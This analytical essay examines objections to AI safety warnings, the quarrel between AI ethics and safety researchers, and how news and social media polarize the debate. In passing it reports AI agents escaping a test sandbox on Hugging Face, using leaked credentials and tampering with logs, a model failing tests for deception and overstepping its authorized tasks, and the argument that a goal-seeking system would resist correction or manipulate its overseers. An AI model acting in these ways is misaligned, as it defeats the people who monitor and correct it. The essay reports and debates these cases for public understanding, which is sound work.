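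Bender and Hanna extended the charge to the whole field of AI safety. According to the netwars review of their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that doomers use "fake scenarios" to frighten people, and that both doomers and boosters ignore the harm AI does now. Eye magazine quotes their complaint that people who worry about humanity's future should be building political will to cut carbon emissions, but that there is instead a "mad dash" toward larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of companies that warn about AI while building it, but it does not apply to people who want those companies to stop building larger models, since Bender and Hanna want that too.

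O'Sullivan gives the most detailed account of who benefits in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power." He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look like humanity's indispensable guardians, which justifies high valuations and weakens democratic oversight, and that safety teams give the companies moral cover. He also says the usual forecast that human-level AI is five to 20 years away is convenient, because it is close enough to justify investment now and far enough away to put off accountability. That last point does not fit every warning, since Paul Christiano's forecast of a high risk of takeover within three years leaves little time to put anything off.

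The most recent objection, about language, comes from Sinha (2026), who argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that panic over rogue machines and utopian hype both depend on "broken metaphors" that treat software as a mind. His example is the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents on a test run got into the platform's servers. Reporters wrote of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency." Sinha writes instead that the agents bypassed the barriers around the test, used leaked credentials to get in and tampered with the logs. His description avoids the metaphor, but software that defeats its restrictions and alters the logs is difficult to control whether or not it has a mind.

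Taken together, these writers rely on four premises:

1. A warning that people could lose control of AI implies that AI is extremely capable.
2. That impression brings AI companies money, recruits and influence over regulation.
3. Attention and political effort are limited, so warnings about the future take them away from present harms.
4. AI is not capable enough, and will not soon be capable enough, for the warnings to be true.

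Only the fourth premise contradicts the safety position. The first two could be true even if the warning is accurate, just as a burglar alarm company profits from true reports of burglaries. The third concerns priorities. A critic who drops the fourth premise can still complain about side effects, but has no reason to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

O'Sullivan mostly does not rely on the fourth premise. He says his proposals do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives, and they include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Safety advocates ask for much the same. Bender and Hanna rely on the fourth premise more, and their evidence is older, since their book went to press in late 2024. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile reply, a blogger objects that they consider only how models learn to predict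 text and ignore the abilities that later training adds. Much of the systems' usefulness now comes from that later training. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing models that could work for long periods on hard, open-ended problems. Anyone arguing that AI is too weak to be dangerous has to account for these newer systems.

### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

The third premise can be checked against what companies and governments did. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote it as a formal argument called the Distraction Argument. It begins with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, companies framing public debate around future risks, and politicians writing laws for future systems. For each effect, they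 asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms.

The evidence appears weak for most of the links critics draw between warnings about catastrophic AI risk and investment, executives' influence over policy, and neglect of current problems. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do, and probably caused much of the worry as well. Executives have also dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. If frightening people were good for business, more industries would do it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

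Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the Distraction Argument is "largely unsupported," though they allowed that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased data, for example, may do nothing about a system that escapes control. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, but anyone can check their evidence, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on ordinary readers point to the same conclusion.

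The remaining disagreement is about emphasis. O'Sullivan and Swoboda's group both cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that it covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that it mentioned these harms but kept its firmest obligations for the most powerful models. Both descriptions are accurate. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its protections against present and future harms at the same time.

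### Who else gives the warnings, and what caution has cost

The second premise, that companies profit from warnings, matters less because people outside the companies also give them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticize the technology freely, and academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed that year's statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. O'Sullivan argues that these people are less independent than they look, because donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, pay for much of the research. That funding is a reason to read the research closely, but it would not explain why Hinton gave up a position at Google.

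Another test is whether companies have made sacrifices for the sake of caution. O'Sullivan thinks they don't make them when it matters. He cites November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman returned while most of the board members who had removed him left the board.

The record for 2026 is more mixed:

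- In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its own staff's access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.
- In August, after the Hugging Face incident, the company announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules under which automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem in another 30. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many workloads stayed paused until the company had moved them to more secure systems.
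- From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).
- In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its standards in alignment tests.

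The pauses are weak evidence of sincerity, because any company would stop work to close a security hole that had led to a break-in elsewhere. They were also short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping." Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the behavior that would call for such a pause.

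The model OpenAI shelved is better evidence, because a company that only wanted to sound impressive would have announced the danger and then sold the product. The reported faults, deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, are also bad advertising, since few customers want an assistant that misleads them. But the delay was short. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his November newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. The episode shows that test results can delay a sale by some weeks, but not what the company would do if the results justified a delay of years.

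### The capture objection

Enthusiasts also accuse safety advocates of serving large companies, but they expect the harm to come from too much regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen compared the debate to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives as the bootleggers because they want the government to license only a few companies, which would shut out start-ups and free, open models.

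Government officials also took up the charge that AI companies promote safety regulation for their own benefit. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whom it would benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

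Sacks and O'Sullivan disagree about what the warnings achieve. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation, whereas O'Sullivan thinks that warnings help companies keep regulation to a minimum. Both can be right only if the companies want rules that sound strict, cost them little and burden their smaller rivals. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes both the complaint that talk of extinction leads to red tape that entrenches large firms and the complaint that it lets firms call for regulation while avoiding rules on the less powerful systems they already sell.

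Regulation can favor large firms. Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million. That is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but 25 percent for a start-up that brings in $40 million. A rule requiring every company to have the audit would protect the larger one, even if nobody intended it to.

A rule that covers only the largest models avoids this problem, because the start-up pays nothing. Newsom vetoed a bill of that type in 2024, partly because he thought it would burden California's AI companies and that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. His second reason conflicts with the capture objection, since extending the rule to smaller models would burden smaller companies. Large companies also have not behaved like bootleggers. Firms rarely fight laws that would protect them from competition, yet major companies other than Anthropic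 opposed SB 53.

Even with an exemption, a start-up that builds on another company's freely available model would suffer if a rule stopped that company from publishing it, and a growing firm would eventually cross the threshold. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the rule. It is a good argument against licenses that only a few companies could obtain, but a poor one against asking the richest developers to publish their test results.

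### The China objection

Andreessen also wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global AI dominance. Enthusiasts still make this argument. In a September 2026 speech to the United Nations, quoted by Sinha, Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins." Trump plainly accepts that AI will be very powerful, which is why he wants the US to go fast.

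A simple inequality shows what he and safety advocates disagree about. A limit on AI is worth having if

*r* × *C* > *l* × *L*

where *r* is how much the limit reduces the probability of a catastrophe, *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be, *l* is how much the limit raises the probability that China takes the lead, and *L* is how bad that would be.

If a limit on AI cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 10, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. Someone who has human extinction in mind will easily accept that it would be, but someone who thinks the worst AI accident would resemble a large cyberattack will not.

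The enthusiast's best reply is that *r* is smaller than it looks, because a Chinese company would build the same dangerous system a few months later. If the true reduction is only half a point, the catastrophe must be 20 times as bad as losing the lead. Safety advocates can answer that a system nobody controls gives its builder no advantage, so winning the race would be worth little. They can also propose an agreement that binds both countries, which would bring *l* close to zero and restore *r*. Informed people who belong to neither camp disagree about whether China would keep such an agreement and whether the US could tell if it didn't.

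O'Sullivan objects that arms-race language rules out cooperation before anyone has tried it, and that companies use their competitors as an excuse to move fast. On this issue O'Sullivan, a critic of hype, agrees with safety advocates.

### The speculation objection

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error," because software is not alive and has no wants. He also complained that nobody had said what observation would prove the fear wrong. Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sinha, who otherwise has little in common with either man, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that calling a model's errors "hallucinations" is a category mistake, because the word implies a mind that normally perceives the truth.

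Andreessen's point about wants proves less than he thought, because the usual account of losing control, which Swoboda and colleagues set out, does not require a living machine. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, and a system that pursues almost any goal does better if it keeps running and gains resources. When its operators notice a mistake and try to correct it, resisting them would therefore help the system pursue its goal. It can resist without having wants, just as a chess program protects its king without having any.

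His complaint about testing was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can check whether a system deceives its testers, goes beyond its instructions or escapes the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI observed such failures in 2026. They do not prove that extinction is likely, but their absence across a long series of capable models would have counted against the warnings.

Some objectors accept that a dangerous system is possible but think people would stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the simple solution to an imagined doomsday computer was "don't build one." Others have pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, or that someone could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They reply that the later checkpoints are unreliable, because a system far better than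 people at planning and persuasion could earn money, obtain resources and manipulate the people in charge of the switch. The earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build, is the most dependable. Campaigners for a pause also recommend not building such a system, though Pinker meant his advice as a reason not to worry.

Swoboda and colleagues also consider the view that the real danger is "human frailty", such as carelessness and malice, and that ordinary measures against it would be enough. They agree that such measures would help. But if "human frailty" covers every mistake anyone could make with AI, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance. If it covers less, some dangers may fall outside it. Finding out which mistakes matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios.

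### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

The best-known dispute among people who want limits on AI is between AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and surveillance, and AI safety. The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when ethics researchers criticized the pause letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, for dwelling on speculative risks. The argument resumed that May, after a short statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

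Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers saw safety researchers as a narrow, well-funded group who drew students, money and officials' attention away from people whom algorithms were hurting. Safety researchers thought their critics answered them with insults such as "fearmongering," and some compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues trace many of these disputes to a factual disagreement about whether people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control. Safety researchers generally expect that they will, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both groups agree that companies neglect their responsibilities and that governments need to set strong rules.

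In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how far the quarrel extends. They collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score 3,536 of them from 1 to 4 on "engagement" (how directly a paper discusses the other field) and "integration" (how far it combines the concerns of both). They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four types of paper.

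| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the papers attack the other field, and of those 32, about 26 come from ethics and 6 from safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on making an image classifier handle noisy pictures would be classified the same way as one whose author was avoiding a fight. The 95 percent figure for disengagement therefore probably reflects mainly specialization. The scores are also approximate. The researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after the researchers had read the model's reasons.

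The two fields engage with each other where their subjects overlap, most often on which values an AI system should follow. About a third of the papers that confront or bridge the fields deal with moal reasoning or with training systems on human preferences, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making systems robust against attack, but none of the papers that confront or bridge the fields do.

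Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a wider gap by looking at co-authorship. They analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors.

These three numbers match exactly if everyone who works in both fields is left out. Let *a* be the number of links between two safety authors, *b* the number between two ethics authors and *c* the number that cross between the fields. Then *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.735 and *b*/(*b* + *c*) = 0.682, so *c* equals both 0.361*a* and 0.466*b*, and (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*) is 0.831. But 51 percent of the authors in the network had published on both subjects, so the headline figure describes only the other 49 percent, who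 specialize in one field. These specialists are more separated than chance would produce, since pairing them at random would keep only about 51 percent of links within a field. However, the criterion for counting someone as a mixed author was loose, because one ethics keyword in a safety researcher's abstract was enough to qualify.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and the two studies support that reading. Ethics and safety researchers attend different conferences and write with different people, but many have done some work on both subjects, and very few spend their time attacking each other. Both fields want AI constrained and differ mainly about how powerful it will become, so it is wrong to present them as opposing camps.

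The pairing could still become true. Bristow and colleagues warn that a perceived two-sided conflict makes it easier for party politics to absorb the debate. One remedy they propose is the "surprising validator," a person who says publicly when the other side is right. O'Sullivan comes close to this in his essay when he grants that the abstract theorists he criticizes helped clarify questions of control and long-term risk.

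### Divisions among safety advocates

Safety advocates also disagree among themselves, which helps explain how critics and enthusiasts can see them so differently. Tegmark divides them into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race. People who would race usually say that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, and they tend to prefer voluntary commitments. People who would not race expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to give someone total power, and they tend to want binding standards like those for new medicines.

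O'Sullivan criticizes Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, who all warn about AI while building it, like Tegmark's first camp. In his manifesto, Andreessen attacks people who want to slow AI down, like the second camp. Each is roughly right about the group he describes but wrong to treat it as representing all safety advocates. People who hear about only one camp can reasonably conclude that safety is a sales pitch, if it is the first, or a campaign against technology, if it is the second.

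Tegmark hoped that naming the camps would correct this, but several readers thought it would make matters worse. One worried that the labels would turn loose groups into real ones, and said that asking people which side they were on invited them to defend an identity rather than examine a belief. Another replied that the two groups wanted opposite outcomes, so an alliance that hid the difference helped only the builders.

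Anthropic also does not fit neatly into either camp, and neither does someone who would accept a responsible developer if global coordination failed. That person may differ from Tegmark only in how likely they think an international halt is. The division between the camps has shifted since 2025, when the companies' heads did not sign Tegmark's statement against superintelligence. In August 2026, according to Axios, all the frontier companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," though "pacing" commits them to much less than a ban.

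Some of the objections to Tegmark's statement would be reasonable in any setting. A reader from OpenAI refused to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and because a ban might drive development into secrecy. Tegmark replied that lawmakers usually agree that something needs a ban before experts settle the wording. This answers the objection about definitions better than the one about secrecy.

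### Which objections need camps

An objection to a safety argument reflects disagreement about AI or policy, rather than polarization, when it would still make sense if the camps did not exist and people heard the argument with no name attached. An objection that would disappear under those conditions depends on who is speaking or on which side people think the speaker is on.

| Objection | Would it stand without camps? | What would help to settle it |
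|---|---|---|
| AI is too weak to be dangerous | Yes | Tests of what new systems can do |
| The danger is speculation | Yes | Incidents, and tests for deception and escape |
| Rules favor large firms | Yes, for some rules | Who has to comply and what it costs |
| Limits help China | Yes | Whether each country could verify an agreement |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Yes, but the evidence is against it | Budgets, laws and news coverage |
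| Warnings profit the speaker | Only as a reason to doubt the speaker | Independent confirmation, or costs the speaker accepts |
| Safety advocates belong to the other side | No | Nothing, because it is not a claim about AI |

Most of the objections would stand even without polarization. Safety advocates who blame polarization for them are avoiding an argument they still have to win, and in some cases, such as licensing, the objector may be right. The third premise is accurate for the last row, since Andreessen, Bender and Hanna place safety advocates on the opposing side, though they don't all draw the line in the same place.

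These are the views of authors, investors and politicians, who argue about AI in public and have reasons to draw sharp lines. Yet LeCun praised Vinsel's essay, and O'Sullivan and Sacks both make the accusation of serving large companies, which suggests that even they borrow freely from each other. A listener can pick up the hype objection from a critic and the China objection from an enthusiast, and so have two reasons to reject a safety argument without belonging to either camp.

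## How news and social media present the debate

Few Americans are AI enthusiasts, and many expect AI to do as much good as harm. Someone who follows the subject on television and social media could still conclude that half the country loves AI and the other half hates it. That mistake could hurt safety advocates, because a listener who expects every speaker to take a side will try to work out which side a safety advocate is on.

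### How coverage can exaggerate a division

Televised debates usually give two sides equal time. A debate between an AI optimist and an AI pessimist therefore spends half its time on a view held by 18 percent of the public, according to Annenberg's summer survey, and leaves out the 35 percent who expect an equal mix of good and harm.

Journalists also have reasons to choose speakers with strong views, who are easier to quote and to tell apart. A Fortune column by Meyer (2023), *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, described three "extreme" positions: the fear that AI threatens civilization, Marc Andreessen's view that everyone should build AI as fast as they can, and the position of Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who dismissed a question about whether today's AI had any good uses. Meyer thought three extremes would make a middle ground even harder to find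 than two.

Yet Meyer noted in the same column that a vast majority of Americans in a recent poll saw AI as an existential threat. A view that is extreme among the people a columnist hears from can be common among the public. Meyer also wrote that people held this view "no doubt" because famous names kept repeating it, but gave no evidence for this claim about the media's influence. Some people may have started to worry after trying ChatGPT themselves.

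Social media platforms often rank posts by engagement (replies, likes and shares). Suppose everyone who answered Annenberg's question posted their answer once, and posts expressing a "very positive" or "very negative" view drew five times as much engagement as the others. The table shows what people would see if a platform displayed posts in proportion to engagement. It leaves out respondents who were not sure.

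| Expected impact of AI | Share of the public (%) | Share of the feed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 9 | 19 |
| Somewhat positive | 11 | 5 |
| Equal mix | 38 | 17 |
| Somewhat negative | 20 | 9 |
| Very negative | 23 | 50 |

If a feed gave the strongest views five times the weight of milder ones, they would fill 70 percent of the feed, although only 32 percent of the public holds them. On a scale from −2 to +2, the variance would be 2.48 in the feed, compared with 1.43 among the public. The kurtosis would be −1.10 instead of −0.66, closer to the −2 of two separate groups, even though nobody had changed their mind. The factor of five is invented, and the real distortion would depend on the platform's formula and on how many people with mild views post.

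### Perceived polarization

Perceived polarization is how divided people believe the public is. Researchers usually ask people where a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would fall on an opinion scale, then compare the gap between the two guesses with the actual gap between the parties' average opinions.

Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* describes a survey of 510 randomly selected Americans by the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 on average and Republicans at about 4.5. Respondents guessed 2.9 for the typical Democrat and 5.1 for the typical Republican, a gap of 2.2 points when the real gap was 1.1. Most of the error was about the other party. For example, Democrats placed Republicans nearly a point too far to the right but were only slightly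 wrong about other Democrats.

People make this mistake on specific issues too. On capital gains tax, Levendusky and Malhotra (2014) found that people overestimated the distance between the parties' voters by 84 percent. *Perceiving political polarization in the United States* (2015) used more than 30 years of national surveys and found that Americans consistently overestimate the political divide.

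Newer evidence suggests that people may instead underestimate how much opinions vary within a party. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, suspected that asking for a single "typical" position hides what people think about the rest of the party. In five studies with 9,405 participants, they used a new task in which people placed tokens for 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans along an 11-point scale of opinion on abortion, border control or gun control. The average position of a party's tokens shows how extreme a participant thinks the party is, and the standard deviation shows how varied they think it is.

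Participants overestimated the average partisan's extremity about as often as they underestimated it. But they underestimated the variety within each party, including their own, by more than half. Dias and colleagues concluded that earlier findings of perceived polarization may partly result from how researchers asked the question.

If people overestimate how extreme AI's critics are, they may expect any critic to want AI banned. If they underestimate how much critics differ, they may not expect a critic to think AI is extremely powerful, as safety advocates do. The second mistake would make the safety position harder to recognize than the first would. Researchers could test this by having participants use Dias and colleagues' tokens to place 20 AI enthusiasts and 20 AI opponents on one scale for AI's power and another for regulation.

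### Whether news coverage adds to the mistake

In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) first searched US newspapers from election years between 2000 and 2012 for the word "polarization" and its variants. They found 1,522 articles and had an assistant code 328 of them. Fewer than half of the articles from 2000 and 2002 used the word to mean political division, compared with nearly 80 percent in 2012. About a quarter of the relevant articles included rude remarks about the other party. Nearly 70 percent of the news stories used individual people as examples, and such examples tend to sway readers more than statistics do.

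Next, they randomly assigned 1,587 adults from a national probability sample to read one of three articles. One described the electorate as deeply divided, another described it as moderate, and the third was about a television program. Participants thought the articles came from USA Today, but the researchers had written them. The table compares people who read the first article with those who read the second. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two articles had the same effect.

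| Measure | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gap between the parties | +3.6% | 0.06 |
| Extremity of the reader's own opinions | −4.5% | 0.016 |
| Warmth toward the other party, from 0 to 100 | −3.6 points | 0.009 |
| Number of things listed as dislikes about the other party | +0.32 | 0.045 |

The article on division made people dislike the other party more but hold milder opinions. Levendusky and Malhotra attribute this to readers not wanting to be like the quarrelsome people in the article. According to their earlier summary, the milder opinions came mostly from people who were already moderate, while dislike grew in everyone.

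The effect on perceived polarization was small and only marginally significant, and part of it may have come from the article about moderation reassuring people. Levendusky and Malhotra discuss a 2014 study by Douglas Ahler, which found that information about a divided electorate made people's opinions more extreme. They think this is because Ahler used volunteers from online panels and gave them numbers instead of a news story.

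If coverage of AI works the same way, a story about "boomers" and "doomers" would push readers toward the middle and make them like both groups less. That would hurt a speaker whom readers see as a doomer, but might not hurt a moderate proposal such as mandatory testing. The analogy is weak, though, because the participants already belonged to a party, while few people belong to an AI camp. The participants also answered right after reading a single article.

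A related problem may affect polls. Druckman, Klar and colleagues report in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that people asked about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" picture politically engaged ideologues, and so express more contempt than they would for an ordinary voter. A poll about "AI safety advocates" might likewise measure what people think of the most alarming advocate they have seen.

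### The 2023 Munk Debate

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and Mitchell, a mismatched pair, argued against them.

The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four speakers, recorded before the debate. LeCun compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, which took long and difficult engineering work. He expected researchers to build human-level AI gradually and to stop if they could not make it safe. He said the chatbots of the time would be "intrinsically unsafe" if anyone could scale them up to human level, but he expected better designs to replace them within five years.

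Mitchell thought reporters exaggerated what AI could do. She complained about a *New York Times* report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had hired a worker to get past an online test meant to block bots. By her account, a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested hiring the worker and typed everything in. She was optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI.

LeCun is therefore close to the enthusiasts on the grid of power and constraint. Mitchell belongs in the opposite corner, with people who think AI's power is overstated but want rules for it, though she does not campaign against the technology. A different motion would have produced different teams, as the next table shows. Its first two rows follow von Wendt's (2023) summary of the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The third follows *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for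 the general public*, which sorts experts into likely sides for a hypothetical debate on regulation.

| Motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development poses an existential threat | Bengio, Tegmark | LeCun, Mitchell |
| Superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future | Bengio, Tegmark, LeCun | Mitchell |
| Too much regulation is a greater danger than too little | LeCun | Bengio, Tegmark, Mitchell |

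The motion also did not specify how large a risk counts as a threat. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later post on LessWrong, quotes Tegmark as saying his side was only arguing that the risk is "not zero percent," and LeCun as calling it "negligible." A listener could agree with both. But von Wendt's summary puts Tegmark's estimate above 10 percent. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, so their estimates differed by a factor of at least 10 million. *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023) lists five ways the two sides talked past each other.

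Even Bengio and Tegmark emphasized different risks. In the interviews, Bengio first discussed people who might direct a powerful system toward catastrophe, deliberately or by mistake. Tegmark also worried that companies, armies and governments would hand their decisions to AI because their rivals had done so, until people no longer controlled anything important. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected this in a comment, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

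Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterward, 64 percent agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) recorded this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the series awards victory to the side that gains support. The Hub's headline instead emphasized that the crowd thought AI was an existential threat. Both descriptions were accurate, but either one alone gives a poor idea of the result.

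The change may not reflect a real shift in opinion. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and some people may not have replied. Munk Debates (2023) also stated that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but this was the net change, which does not show how many people switched. The result would have been the same if 10 percent had switched from yes to no and 7 percent from no to yes.

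The two-sided format still left room for the safety position here. Bengio and Tegmark had half the stage to argue for it, and nearly two-thirds of the voters ended up on their side. LeCun, an enthusiast, and Mitchell, a skeptic, shared the other half, so the audience saw one "no" instead of two conflicting reasons for it. Von Wendt, a supporter of safety research who admitted to being heavily biased, speculated that this helped LeCun, who looked moderate next to Mitchell.

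### What the news reports about AI's dangers

Content analysis, the systematic coding of many articles, can show whether a staged debate is typical of coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that reported an effect of AI on people or society, summarize the negative effects in each, and assign each negative effect to one of seven risk categories from a repository compiled at MIT. On 300 effects that the researchers had labeled by hand, the model scored 0.90 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

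The model found 20,935 articles that reported some effect of AI, and 12,385 of them mentioned at least one negative effect. The other 41 percent presumably reported only good or neutral effects. Allaham and colleagues did not analyze benefits further, so their study cannot show how often articles weighed benefits against harms.

The next table gives the share of US articles on negative effects that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several. The political labels come from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news sources.

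| Kind of risk | All US outlets (%) | Left-wing outlets (%) | Right-wing outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Another 20 percent of the US articles mentioned failures and limits of AI systems. This category includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so the share about catastrophe was probably much smaller. Misuse could also be catastrophic, but left-wing outlets, for example, only occasionally mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. Present and near-term harms dominated coverage of AI's dangers in this sample, which is further evidence against the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

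Left-wing and right-wing outlets often reported different dangers under the same heading. On malicious use, right-wing outlets warned of the government making AI "woke," while left-wing outlets worried about AI promoting extremist content. On discrimination, right-wing outlets complained of bias against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and on Porscha Woodruff, whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant.

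The difference in how outlets covered system failures is the most relevant to safety arguments. Left-wing outlets stressed what AI could not do, such as follow a real moral compass, which fits the skeptical critics' view that AI is too weak to trust. Right-wing outlets stressed dangerous abilities and the possible loss of human control, which fits the safety position. By 2026, however, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Either the coverage changed after 2024, or people did not get their opinions on this question from outlets on their own side.

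Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they looked for, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and fewer than 500 of the 7,893 US articles came from outlets rated as right-wing. The association they found also doesn't establish cause. Right-wing outlets may have made readers worry about censorship by AI, or they may have written about it because their readers were already worried.

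Allaham and colleagues review older studies, which reached mixed results on partisan coverage. A 2018 study of British news found that right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized ethics. A few years later, a study of British headlines found no strong polarization.

None of this shows how reporters present the people who hold the safety position, because Allaham and colleagues coded what might go wrong but not who warned about it. To measure this, researchers could record every speaker an article quotes, whether that speaker thinks AI is powerful and wants it constrained, and what label the reporter uses. Labels such as "doomer" would matter most, because people use that one for both Amodei and the campaigners who want to stop him.

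### What people discuss online

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, compared newspapers with Twitter, now X, from 2018 to 2024. They used a computer model to find recurring topics in millions of articles and posts. The model represents words as points in space, with words used in similar ways close together. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

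Researchers identified three main disputes: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from large amounts of computing, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Only the last resembles the quarrel between enthusiasts and opponents. On Twitter, the words closest to the topic they labeled "existential risk" included "destroy," "wipe out" and "utopia." Hope and fear about very powerful AI thus appeared in similar contexts, though the topic model cannot show whether the same people expressed both.

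The professionals did not talk as if they belonged to opposing camps. When asked about conflicts between their goals, such as fairness and accuracy, most were unsure or ambivalent, and some denied that any conflict existed. They also found it hard to explain their work to people who had encountered AI in a different setting, since someone who knows it from cancer treatment may see it very differently from someone who knows it from stories about bias. So people can misunderstand each other about AI without being on opposing sides.

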